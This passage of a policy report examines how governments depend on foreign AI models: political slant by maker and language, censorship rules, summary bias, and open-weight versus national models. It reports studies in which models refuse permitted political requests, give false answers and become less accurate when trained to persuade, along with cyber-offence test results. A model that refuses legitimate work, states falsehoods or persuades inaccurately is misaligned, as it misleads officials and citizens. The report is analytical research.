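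The best-known early evidence that models differ by origin is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, published in late 2024 by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, without asking for opinions. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked it to rate the writer's probable view of the person, from very negative to very positive. American models questioned in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models questioned in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably.

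That comparison changes both the maker and the language, and language also had a separate effect, since the same model gave different assessments in different languages. The American models also differed from one another, notably on progressive values. All 19 models are now about two years old, so the study is better evidence that makers can influence their models' assessments than of how today's models behave.

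*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) tested seven small open-weight models from seven companies, before and after post-training, to find the stage at which preferences between countries arise. Bladon and Bent described incidents between two countries, such as the shooting down of a stray military aircraft, and asked each model which country had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, six of the seven models had only weak preferences. Afterwards, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1.

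Post-training moved six of the seven models towards their makers' country or region. The three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. Seven tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence. A test that also considers the size of the shifts gives stronger support, but only Qwen clearly favoured China after post-training.

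A model can also absorb a government's views from its training text, without the company choosing this. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched an open collection of training text and found more than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. When they trained an open-weight model further on scripted news, its answers about Chinese leaders and institutions became more favourable. They also asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, and human raters judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 per cent of the time.

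An American company's model thus repeated some of the Chinese state's framing to people who wrote in Chinese. Waight and colleagues found that, across 37 countries, models tended to be more pro-government in the languages of countries with less media freedom. A government that controls its press may therefore find that a foreign model already favors it in the national language.

These results are compatible with Bladon and Bent's. Their test forces a choice between two countries, and they acknowledge that it may miss preferences a model had before post-training.

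### What home states demand

The American government's published demands about ideology apply to the AI models it buys for itself. In July 2025 Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which allows federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers have followed two principles. A model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and it must be a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

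The order's idea of neutrality is itself political. It calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" a destructive ideology and includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism under that heading. A ministry in another country that is legally required to look for indirect discrimination would want to know whether its supplier had trained the model to avoid those concepts.

The order doesn't require a supplier to do that. A supplier can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specifications or test results, and it doesn't have to reveal the weights. If it breaks the contract and doesn't fix the breach, it pays for removing the model.

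*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), turned the order into contract terms that December. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. The guidance exempts national security systems and lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. The Energy Department followed in May with *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), which set mandatory procedures for its own contracts.

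None of these requirements apply when a provider serves a foreign ministry. They could still affect the ministry, because a provider may find it cheaper to train one model for everybody than to keep a separate version for the U.S. government. However, the easiest way for a provider to comply is to publish some documents without changing the model.

Dependent states could copy the part of the guidance that lets agencies ask a supplier about any training done outside the United States and any change made to comply with another government's regulations. A Portuguese ministry, for example, could ask the same company what it had changed to satisfy the US government.

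Commerce Secretary Lutnick said his department had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which sounds like a more direct demand. The changes Anthropic disclosed concerned security testing and a filter against misuse, not political answers. Bove adds that the company would assign research teams to keep its models from running afoul of government priorities. If those priorities stay within cyber security, they will hardly affect a benefits office abroad. But the arrangement gives officials a regular way to ask for more, and foreign customers might not learn of those requests.

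China sets explicit rules for what models tell the public. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes the 2023 measures on generative AI, which require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies whose services could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. In 2024, 238 services did so. By November 2025 the total was 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

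Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, a hundred times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 per cent of them, DeepSeek's about 36 per cent, Baidu's 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No model from outside China refused more than 3 per cent. The Chinese models refused much less on topics that censors tolerate, which suggests that general caution does not explain the gap. ChatGLM, which refused the least of the four, came out before the measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu say their study cannot establish the cause.

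Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A false answer is worse than a refusal because an official may put it in a briefing instead of looking elsewhere.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the political element more cleanly by changing only whether each request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. These models were also more restrictive with requests that would help people organise than with mere criticism, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found the same pattern in censorship on Chinese social media. It is less clear whether Chinese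 models refuse more political requests overall, because the result depended on which models Liu and colleagues compared.

How much this affects a ministry depends on its work. Pan and Xu chose many of their questions because censors had suppressed the subject. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) covered a broader set of topics from July to September 2025, and DeepSeek's models refused only 2.5 per cent of the time in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese. The China desk of a foreign ministry might get a refusal within hours of starting to use such a model, but a housing office could use it for years without getting one.

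### How well the maker's country predicts the slant

In the clearest recent tests, Chinese and American models often do not take opposite sides on questions that divide the two countries, which suggests that models don't mainly reflect their home state's outlook.

In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to score two dull but realistic policies from 0 to 100. One was a shared digital customs platform and the other a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. The text stayed the same except for the foreign power said to support the policy. Half the time the model gave only a number, and half the time it also had to give a short reason. These are the average scores under American and Chinese endorsement:

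| Model | US, score only | China, score only | US, with a reason | China, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 54.5 | 72.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 49.9 | 85.0 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 | 84.8 | 74.8 | 61.5 |

The American models rated policies lower when China backed them, as the theory predicts. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, did the same once it had to explain its ratings, and it lowered its ratings even more for policies Russia backed. The experiment had only ten runs for each combination of policy and endorser, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

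Such a penalty may be reasonable, since a careful human analyst would also ask who would control a customs platform that China supported. But the model's output doesn't show how much this question counted, and the model may weigh it as someone in Washington would. A ministry in Kazakhstan, which trades with both China and the United States, might want the concern listed separately so that its own officials could judge it.

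Martorell and colleagues also swapped the nationalities in their requests for help taking power, using 12 American and 12 Chinese models. The models refused less often when asked to help others take power from the United States than when asked to help Americans take power from others. Both American and Chinese models showed this difference, but it was small. When the requests set the American side against the Chinese side, swapping the two changed refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points.

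The choice of model mattered far more, with average refusal rates ranging from about 1 to 35 per cent. A ministry that changes supplier may therefore see a big change in what the model will do, even if both suppliers are American. On average, the models were also more reluctant when the request came from an AI agent, so agencies should test for this before they let AI agents pass work to one another. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so models may behave differently with it on.

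The language of a question can affect a model's answer as much as who made the model. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, found that the same models assessed the war in Ukraine differently depending on the language used. A government that works in two languages could therefore get different assessments from the same supplier.

All of these measures are sensitive to how the model is tested. Buyl and colleagues avoided opinion questionnaires because models answer them inconsistently and react to small changes in wording. In Chupilkin's experiment, just asking DeepSeek for a reason cut its score for Chinese-backed policies by 23 points. A headline that calls a model "pro-American" or "left-wing" may therefore describe the test as much as the model. It is more useful for a ministry to know how the model behaves when it does the ministry's own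 work.

### What happens in summaries

Summarising is one of the most common government uses of AI, and it is less obviously political than answering a question about Hong Kong. Britain's Consult tool already sorts the public's replies to government consultations.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on a similar task, summarising Americans' written opinions on ten public questions. For two of the questions, the study collected 1,000 opinions each and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. The summaries were worse at representing people who said yes. The gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was up to 0.08 for a question about tariffs and about 0.02 for one about AI. It almost vanished when the researchers picked groups of the same size at random.

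These scores measure how well a summary reflects an opinion, not the share of replies it leaves out. They come from a model specially trained for grading, which agreed only moderately with human judges. Still, the gap appeared in all the models, Chinese and American. It looks like a side effect of summarising, which favours points that many people make clearly, so changing supplier would probably not remove it.

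In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise debates in the European Parliament and checked how well each speaker was represented. The summaries tended to leave out speakers from the middle of a debate and were less accurate for those who did not speak English. They represented left-of-centre parties better than others, mainly because they included more of what those parties' members had said. A reader could come away with a lopsided idea of the debate even if nobody intended it.

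### Ten thousand replies

Suppose a ministry wants to accept housing allowance applications only online, and 10,000 people reply to its consultation. Of these, 1,100 object that people without internet access will lose out. (These figures are invented.) A model reads all the replies but reports only 990 of these objections. It misses one in ten, perhaps because many of the people whose objections it misses tell a personal story instead of stating an argument.

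The minister's briefing lists every objection raised in at least 10 per cent of replies. The objection appears in 11 per cent of them but is reported at 9.9 per cent, so it is left off the list. The slant matters for objections near the threshold, but it would have made little difference to one raised in 3,000 replies or in 200.

Suppose 20 ministries hold similar consultations about moving their services online, with the same number of replies and objections. If each used its own team of officials, some teams would count too many objections and others too few. If a typical team is off by 110 and the teams' errors are independent, the typical error across all 20 is 110 × √20, or about 490 out of 22,000 objections. The single model would miss 110 objections in every consultation, or 2,200 in total.

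Real teams are less independent than that. Officials often have similar educations and live in similar places, and most have internet access. If any two teams' errors have a correlation of 0.25, the typical error across the government rises to about 1,180.

| Who reads the replies | Error in one ministry | Error across 20 ministries |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with independent errors | 110 too many or too few | About 490 too many or too few |
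| Teams whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 | 110 too many or too few | About 1,180 too many or too few |
| One model | 110 too few | 2,200 too few |

The model is no worse than the officials in any single ministry, but its error is more serious because it repeats across ministries. People without internet access are disadvantaged in housing, tax and health at once. If other governments buy the same model, they may overlook the same people.

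A repeated error is also easier to find if ministries pool their checks. Suppose each ministry has officials read 500 of its replies and compare their notes with the model's. About 55 replies would contain the internet objection, and the model would miss it in five or six of them. If the model missed only 3 per cent of other objections, a ministry would expect one or two misses in 55 replies and could easily put the difference down to luck. Across 20 ministries, the model would miss the internet objection about 110 times, compared with an expected 33, which is very unlikely to be luck. The government could then fix the problem once for every ministry, which it could not do with 20 teams that each had different blind spots.

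### From the draft to the decision

An official normally reviews the model's output before it informs a decision. Complaints from Gennai's users show that many of them notice bad output, but officials can correct errors in the text more easily than omissions. An official who reads that 990 people raised an objection has no reason to suspect that another 110 did too, unless she reads the original replies, which the model was meant to make unnecessary.

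A draft can also change the mind of the person who edits it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side argued more for that side, and in a survey afterwards, their own opinions had also shifted towards it. Many people have no firm view on this topic. An official with 20 years' experience of housing law may be harder to sway on housing, but perhaps not on a subject that is new to her.

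The largest study of deliberate persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). Its experiments tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Post-training for persuasion increased a model's persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and the right instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Both had a larger effect than making the model bigger or tailoring its arguments to the listener. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

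A ministry can write a model's instructions, but the provider controls post-training, which had the larger effect, so the provider may be better able to slant the model's output deliberately. However, the models tested were used to persuade members of the public. A benefits letter or a summary leaves much less room for argument, so the percentages do not carry over to ordinary office work.

### What a ministry can change

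Ministries can correct some slants themselves by instructing a model to use the government's name for a disputed territory, follow national discrimination law, or list a foreign backer's risks separately from a policy's merits. The South Korean government could have changed the Dokdo answer this way in its own applications, but not in its citizens' ChatGPT accounts.

Instructions work less well against a slant that the model doesn't state explicitly. Cunningham and colleagues told their models to give equal attention to all speakers, but the biases remained. They had more success when the models summarised each speech separately under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position and proposals, before combining the results. This significantly reduced the disadvantage of speaking in the middle, but the gaps between parties and between languages persisted.

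The ministry with 10,000 replies could similarly have the model label each reply separately and use ordinary software to count the labels. That would stop the model from overlooking a reply among thousands of others, but it would not help if the model failed to recognise the objection even when reading that reply by itself.

Providers limit how much a customer can change a model. Guidance from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) describes customers' standing instructions as additions to the provider's own, so a ministry can't delete the provider's rules. Providers that let customers further train a private copy of a model usually keep that copy on their own systems and apply the same usage policy.

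Even the American government has struggled to remove these limits. In March 2026, the General Services Administration drafted a contract clause that would have barred AI systems from refusing a request because of the supplier's own policies, and would have prohibited foreign AI outright. The June version dropped the first rule and softened the second, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. A ministry in a smaller country is unlikely to get suppliers to accept a rule that the American government dropped.

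### A comparison that would settle it

The existing tests mostly use invented scenarios and examine only the model's answer. A government could learn more by testing models on its own closed files. It could take 2,000 past cases and consultation replies, have two officials independently record what each one contains, and give them all to six models, perhaps three American, two Chinese and one French, with the same instructions and in the national language. Some files would be paired, differing in only one detail, such as a claimant's nationality or the country behind a bid. Graders would not know which model had produced each result.

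If the American models resembled one another and differed from the Chinese ones, the home state's influence would be the most likely explanation. If the American models differed from one another as much as from the Chinese ones, the companies' choices would matter more. A slant that all six shared would probably be a side effect, and switching suppliers would not remove it. The government should then run the files again with its best local instructions and have officials edit half of the drafts as they normally would. If the slant disappeared from the finished letters and briefings, the ministry could manage it.

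To find out whether anyone is deliberately slanting a model, the government would have to repeat the test whenever the provider updates it, and test the old version alongside the new one for as long as the old one is available. The strongest evidence would be a change that followed a demand from the provider's home state, moved in the direction demanded, and did not appear in models from other countries.

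## Whether open-weight and national models offer a way out

A government that finds a slant it cannot correct, or fears another shutdown like the one in June, may want a model that no foreign company or state controls. Its four main options, in rising order of cost, are to host a foreign closed model in a national data centre, run an open-weight model on its own hardware, train a model jointly with other states, or build a national frontier model. In practice all four leave it dependent on chips that American companies design and TSMC manufactures.

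### A foreign closed model in a national data centre

Companies market this option heavily. In July 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford published a survey of projects by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI that the sellers presented as a matter of sovereignty. They searched company announcements, technical blogs and press reports. They counted an Nvidia project if the company or its official partner called it an "AI factory", Nvidia's name for a ready-made AI data centre, and an OpenAI project if it belonged to one of the company's programmes for countries, for Europe or for education. By June they had found 18 OpenAI projects and Nvidia AI factories in 25 countries.

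Meinhardt and colleagues sorted the cloud companies' products mainly by who runs the machines. In the simplest kind, the American company runs everything and adds software controls over where data goes and who can read it. In others, a local organisation operates the system, as Thales does for S3NS. A few systems have no connection to the company's global network, or even to the internet. The researchers did not map these because many are secret, but they mention one in Malaysia and Amazon's system for British intelligence agencies.

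This method measures marketing as much as control. The researchers left Amazon's ordinary regional data centres out of the simplest category, for example, because the company did not sell them under the sovereignty label. They also relied on published descriptions and did not test whether the controls work. (Their institute has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the four researchers is a consultant to Google, though the conclusions do none of these companies much of a favour.)

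The main finding is that the products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. For example, a country that buys Nvidia's whole package owns the machines, but would have to rewrite a lot of code to move to chips from AMD or Intel. OpenAI lets partner countries adapt its models to their languages, but not inspect the models or retrain them independently. The data centres it builds with these countries seem likely to run only OpenAI's models, so a country that lost access to those models might have nothing else to run there. OpenAI can also shelve a project, as it did with Stargate UK.

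Local hosting protects a ministry's files, and nobody abroad can switch off a disconnected copy. If a ministry had held a disconnected copy of Fable 5 in June, the model would have kept working. But the ministry would have needed the US government's permission to receive the copy, and Anthropic would have needed a licence to replace it with a newer one.

### An open-weight model on national hardware

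The maker of an open-weight model cannot change or retire a copy that a ministry runs itself. Even *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute that is mostly about the danger of misuse, describes this as a real benefit.

Storing an open-weight model costs much less than running it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, consists of 2.8 trillion numbers, which would fit on a single hard disk at one byte each. Moonshot recommends running it on a linked group of at least 64 AI chips. Many users will therefore rent it from a cloud company, and a ministry that does so can lose access if the company suspends its account, just as with a closed model.

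Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and own enough hardware to run them. They estimate that a national facility for government and critical infrastructure would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language adds less than $10 million.

Open-weight models can be very cheap to use. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The gap was wider between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. These figures use the developers' list prices. A ministry that runs models on its own chips pays for the chips even when they are idle, so its savings depend on how busy it can keep them. The newest Chinese models are also not always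 cheaper than American ones. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot charges as much for that model as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol, though half as much as Anthropic does for Opus 5.5.

A ministry that runs its own model also has to do work that a provider would otherwise do, such as watching for misuse and patching the surrounding software. It still depends on foreign developers to publish better models.

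### How far behind the open-weight models are

The most careful official test of a recent open-weight model covers only hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the British institute's American counterpart.)

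In the first test, the model had to turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

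The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average, Kimi K3 to step 17 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models managed it in six and seven of theirs.

The network had no defenders, so these figures are weak evidence about attacks on a well-run ministry. UK AISI and CAISI also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and a foreign ministry usually cannot buy them that way. If its defenders have to use a public version that refuses some security work, the practical gap between that version and the open-weight model may be smaller than the gap in scores. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

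In a separate study, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that the narrower gap did not show whether open-weight models would soon match Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large jumps in April.

These results are already dated, because Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Moonshot says this reduced the model's hacking skills, so the model's gains in general ability may not carry over to the two governments' tests.

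In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the general ability of open-weight and closed models using an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights were released to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
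|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (Amazon) | 175 |

The lag grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. On the later date it still led the open-weight models with a score of 337, while Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368. Raschka adds that the companies may have had models this good in private for longer. That matters less to a ministry, which could not have bought them.

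Other measurements give a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, up from three in an earlier estimate. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones, likely because developers can train for a public test, on purpose or by accident. A ministry's case files are also private, so the longer figure may be the better guide to how an open-weight model would do on them.

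### Whether routine work needs the frontier

Most Japanese government agencies were using generative AI by September 2025. By Raschka's measure, no publicly available closed model matched the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro until September 2026. An office that was satisfied with AI-written drafts and summaries in 2025 could therefore download a better model today, provided it handles the national language well. General scores are not enough to establish that, so officials would have to test the model on their own files.

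The market seems to be moving toward open models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use them for repetitive automation, which describes much administrative work. Elsewhere, Interconnects notes that costs fall steeply once an open model can do a task, but that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

Of those new tasks, running agents is the most likely to matter to a benefits office, and small differences in quality add up over an agent's many steps. Suppose, with invented figures and independent errors, that a closed model gets 99.5 per cent of steps right and an open-weight model 99 per cent. If each claim takes 20 steps, the closed model makes at least one mistake in about 10 per cent of claims and the open-weight model in about 18 per cent. The office could reasonably pay for the better model,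 or it could keep working the old way for some months until an open-weight model catches up.

Cyber defence is a harder case because defenders need tools good enough to counter current attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski think much of the work, such as sorting logs and reviewing code, does not need the newest model, but they call an older one "a floor, not parity".

A government could run its routine work on open-weight models and buy frontier models for the few jobs that need them. A cutoff would then disrupt only those jobs, and routine work such as paying housing allowances would continue. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to regularly rehearse switching between the two kinds of model. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president similarly told national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

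### Who will publish the next model

A ministry that uses the best open-weight models depends on China to release the next ones. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed new export limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that concern about American models such as Mythos had made Beijing keener to protect its own.

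Nine days later Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that the world should encourage open source and openness. Some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi next raised the need for security and control, and argues that the government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, as it had promised, so the government had not stopped open-weight releases by then.

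Moonshot has commercial reasons to keep releasing its model weights. It stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) suggests that giving the weights away lets the model spread on other companies' machines. By the same reasoning, a Chinese company with plenty of chips might prefer to keep its best model to itself.

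The removal of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro may show what a compromise between openness and control would look like. If Chinese companies keep publishing strong models with their most dangerous skills reduced, a benefits office will hardly be affected, but a cyber defence team will have a fallback that is weakest at the tasks where the team most needs it.

If China did stop releasing open-weight models, ministries would keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro until someone else published a better one. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. By this measure, losing Chinese releases would be a nuisance for most offices, as long as American companies kept publishing their own.

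Those companies obey American law, though, and in July there were reports that the US government might also restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. An association of 179 start-up founders and companies objected, and a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that defenders need open models as good as the attackers'. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for the opposite. If the US persuaded its allies to adopt such a restriction, it would control their access to both the American models they prefer and the Chinese models they could fall back on.

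The failure of America's encryption controls in the 1990s suggests that governments would struggle to stop the spread of AI models that have already been published, but it is a poor guide to whether companies will publish new ones. Academics had published the mathematics behind encryption, and a competent programmer could turn it into a working program. A frontier model can't be built from a journal article alone, so a company has to spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing one and then choose to give it away. Encryption also ran on an ordinary computer, whereas running Kimi K3 as Moonshot recommends takes 64 scarce chips, which the United States can refuse to license.

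### What training a model costs

A government could train its own model instead of waiting. Woodward and Rogoyski collected the cost estimates below, some of which are projections from older data.

| | Item | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Britain's Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million (about $675 million) |
| Budget | Expansion of Britain's public computing power by 2030 | £2 billion |
| Target | The European Union's InvestAI programme | €200 billion |
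| Proposal | EuroStack | €300 billion over ten years |
| Cost | Training one frontier model in 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Cost | Training one frontier model in late 2027 | $1 billion to $3 billion |
| Cost | A cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3 billion to $5 billion |
| Cost | A one-gigawatt AI data centre | Nearly $40 billion |

Britain's fund looks big enough to pay for a training run, but it could not also buy the cluster, and it was not designed to do either. It works like a venture capital firm, typically investing £1 million to £10 million at a time, and has backed companies that design medicines and materials. It also offers start-ups up to a million hours of chip time, which a cluster of 100,000 chips would use in ten hours.

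The growth in the cost of training frontier models is a bigger obstacle than the current cost. According to Epoch AI's modelling, the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, a run that cost $500 million in 2026 would cost about $17 billion in 2030. At 3.5 times a year, the rate since 2020, it would cost $75 billion. Growth may be slowing because power, capital and data are running short, and at 1.5 times a year the run would cost $2.5 billion in 2030. A government committing to a frontier programme would therefore face a thirtyfold range in what a training run might cost four years later.

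Matching an older model gets cheaper quickly. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a $500 million model would cost about $60 million to reproduce two years later, even if chips got no cheaper. Many governments could afford that. But they can already download a free model that is about three months behind the best, so performance is a weak reason to build one that is two years behind. Better reasons are to know exactly what went into the model, to serve languages that the big companies neglect, and to retain people who could train a new one if the free releases stopped.

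### A model trained by several states

Countries that trained a model jointly would share the cost and would no longer depend on a foreign provider or its home state for the model itself. They would depend on one another instead. A treaty would have to settle who pays for the next version and whether a majority could stop one member from using the model. Giving each member a full copy of the weights would prevent such a cutoff.

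So far states have pooled hardware more than models. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" under InvestAI, with about 100,000 processors each. Together they would hold fewer processors than Colossus 2, a single American data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which has some 550,000. Europe would import the processors and, on Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, pay roughly twice the American price for industrial electricity.

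EuroStack is more ambitious and much less certain. It is a set of proposals for an independent European digital infrastructure, with spending of €300 billion over ten years in the best-known version. That is €30 billion a year for the whole infrastructure, including AI models, whereas Leicht estimates that a coalition of democracies would need $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, to build a frontier model. Some sympathisers, including Rikap and the economist Aline Blankertz, dislike the spending plan. They want Europe to invest in core technologies, above all cloud services, and to use public purchasing, rather than give large sums to would-be national champions.

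Supporters of a joint project can point to Galileo, the satellite navigation system that European states built together despite their alliance with the United States. Galileo illustrates how allies stop trusting assurances, but it is a poorer guide to what building an alternative to American AI would involve. A navigation satellite accurate to within a few metres is still useful ten years later, so Galileo lost little by opening for service in 2016, long after GPS. A joint AI model that took as long to build would be obsolete by the time it was released, and its owners would have to replace it every year or so.

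Galileo was also easy to adopt, because a phone can use it and GPS at the same time and both are free. A second AI model is harder for a ministry to adopt, because it must be tested separately and needs computing time for every request.

### A national frontier model

The most expensive option removes the foreign provider, its home state and any slant either might have introduced on purpose. Woodward and Rogoyski see no country outside the United States and China on a credible path to it. The United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and has its own family of open-weight models, Falcon. But the country still relies on American chips, and to get them it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

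Most national programmes aim lower. South Korea has chosen five teams to build national models and gives them money and computing power. A group of British firms planned to release an open-weight national model in late 2026, trained on the supercomputer Isambard-AI in Bristol. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws some 25 to 35 times as much. In Nigeria, the company Awarri worked with the government on N-ATLAS, an open-source model for African languages. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, the usual way to make a local model is still to adapt an American open-weight one. The adapted model handles the national language better than the original but retains much of the American company's training.

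Switzerland went further with Apertus, which two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. They trained it from scratch and published the training data and code along with the weights, so outsiders can look for the source of a bias instead of guessing from the model's answers. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of Kimi K3's total. This openness may be worth some loss of ability for a public body that must explain its decisions, but Apertus would be a poor choice for finding vulnerabilities before attackers do.

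Mistral, the French company that politicians rallied to after the June shutdown, is a commercial alternative. It publishes the weights of many of its models, and Digital Matters' *Mistral Large 4 vs Kimi K3 vs Qwen3.8* (2026) compares Mistral Large 4 with two Chinese rivals for use by small teams. Raschka's two open-weight leaders in December were Chinese and American. France has legal authority over Mistral, but to Portugal it is one more foreign supplier. It could still be useful if Portugal did not rent it through an American cloud, because an American order to American companies would not cover it.

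In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), James Landay, one of the researchers behind the Stanford survey, says that governments can become more independent by investing in start-ups. But foreign companies may buy those start-ups. DeepMind began in London and now belongs to Google's parent company, and Canada's Cohere agreed this year to take over Germany's Aleph Alpha.

A provider that stayed national would also have some power over its government, especially if officials had no other supplier. But that government could pass a law to make the company keep serving it, which Portugal, for example, cannot do with OpenAI.

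## Whether the dependence concentrates power over the long run

Few governments will ever build a frontier model, so most will depend on foreign ones for as long as those models are worth having. This dependence could put them at a small disadvantage that stays about the same for decades or grows every year. It is hard to tell which from 2026 alone, because most of the evidence concerns single events such as the June shutdown.

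Dependence on foreign AI models can affect three balances of power. The first is between states, and concerns what Washington or Beijing can get from a government such as Portugal's. The second is between states and companies, and depends on whether governments command the providers or have to bargain with them. The third is inside the dependent state, where the executive (ministers and the offices they run) may gain power over parliament, the courts and the auditors. One purchase can shift these balances in different directions. A prime minister who puts a foreign model in every ministry, for example, may lose power to Washington but gain power over parliament.

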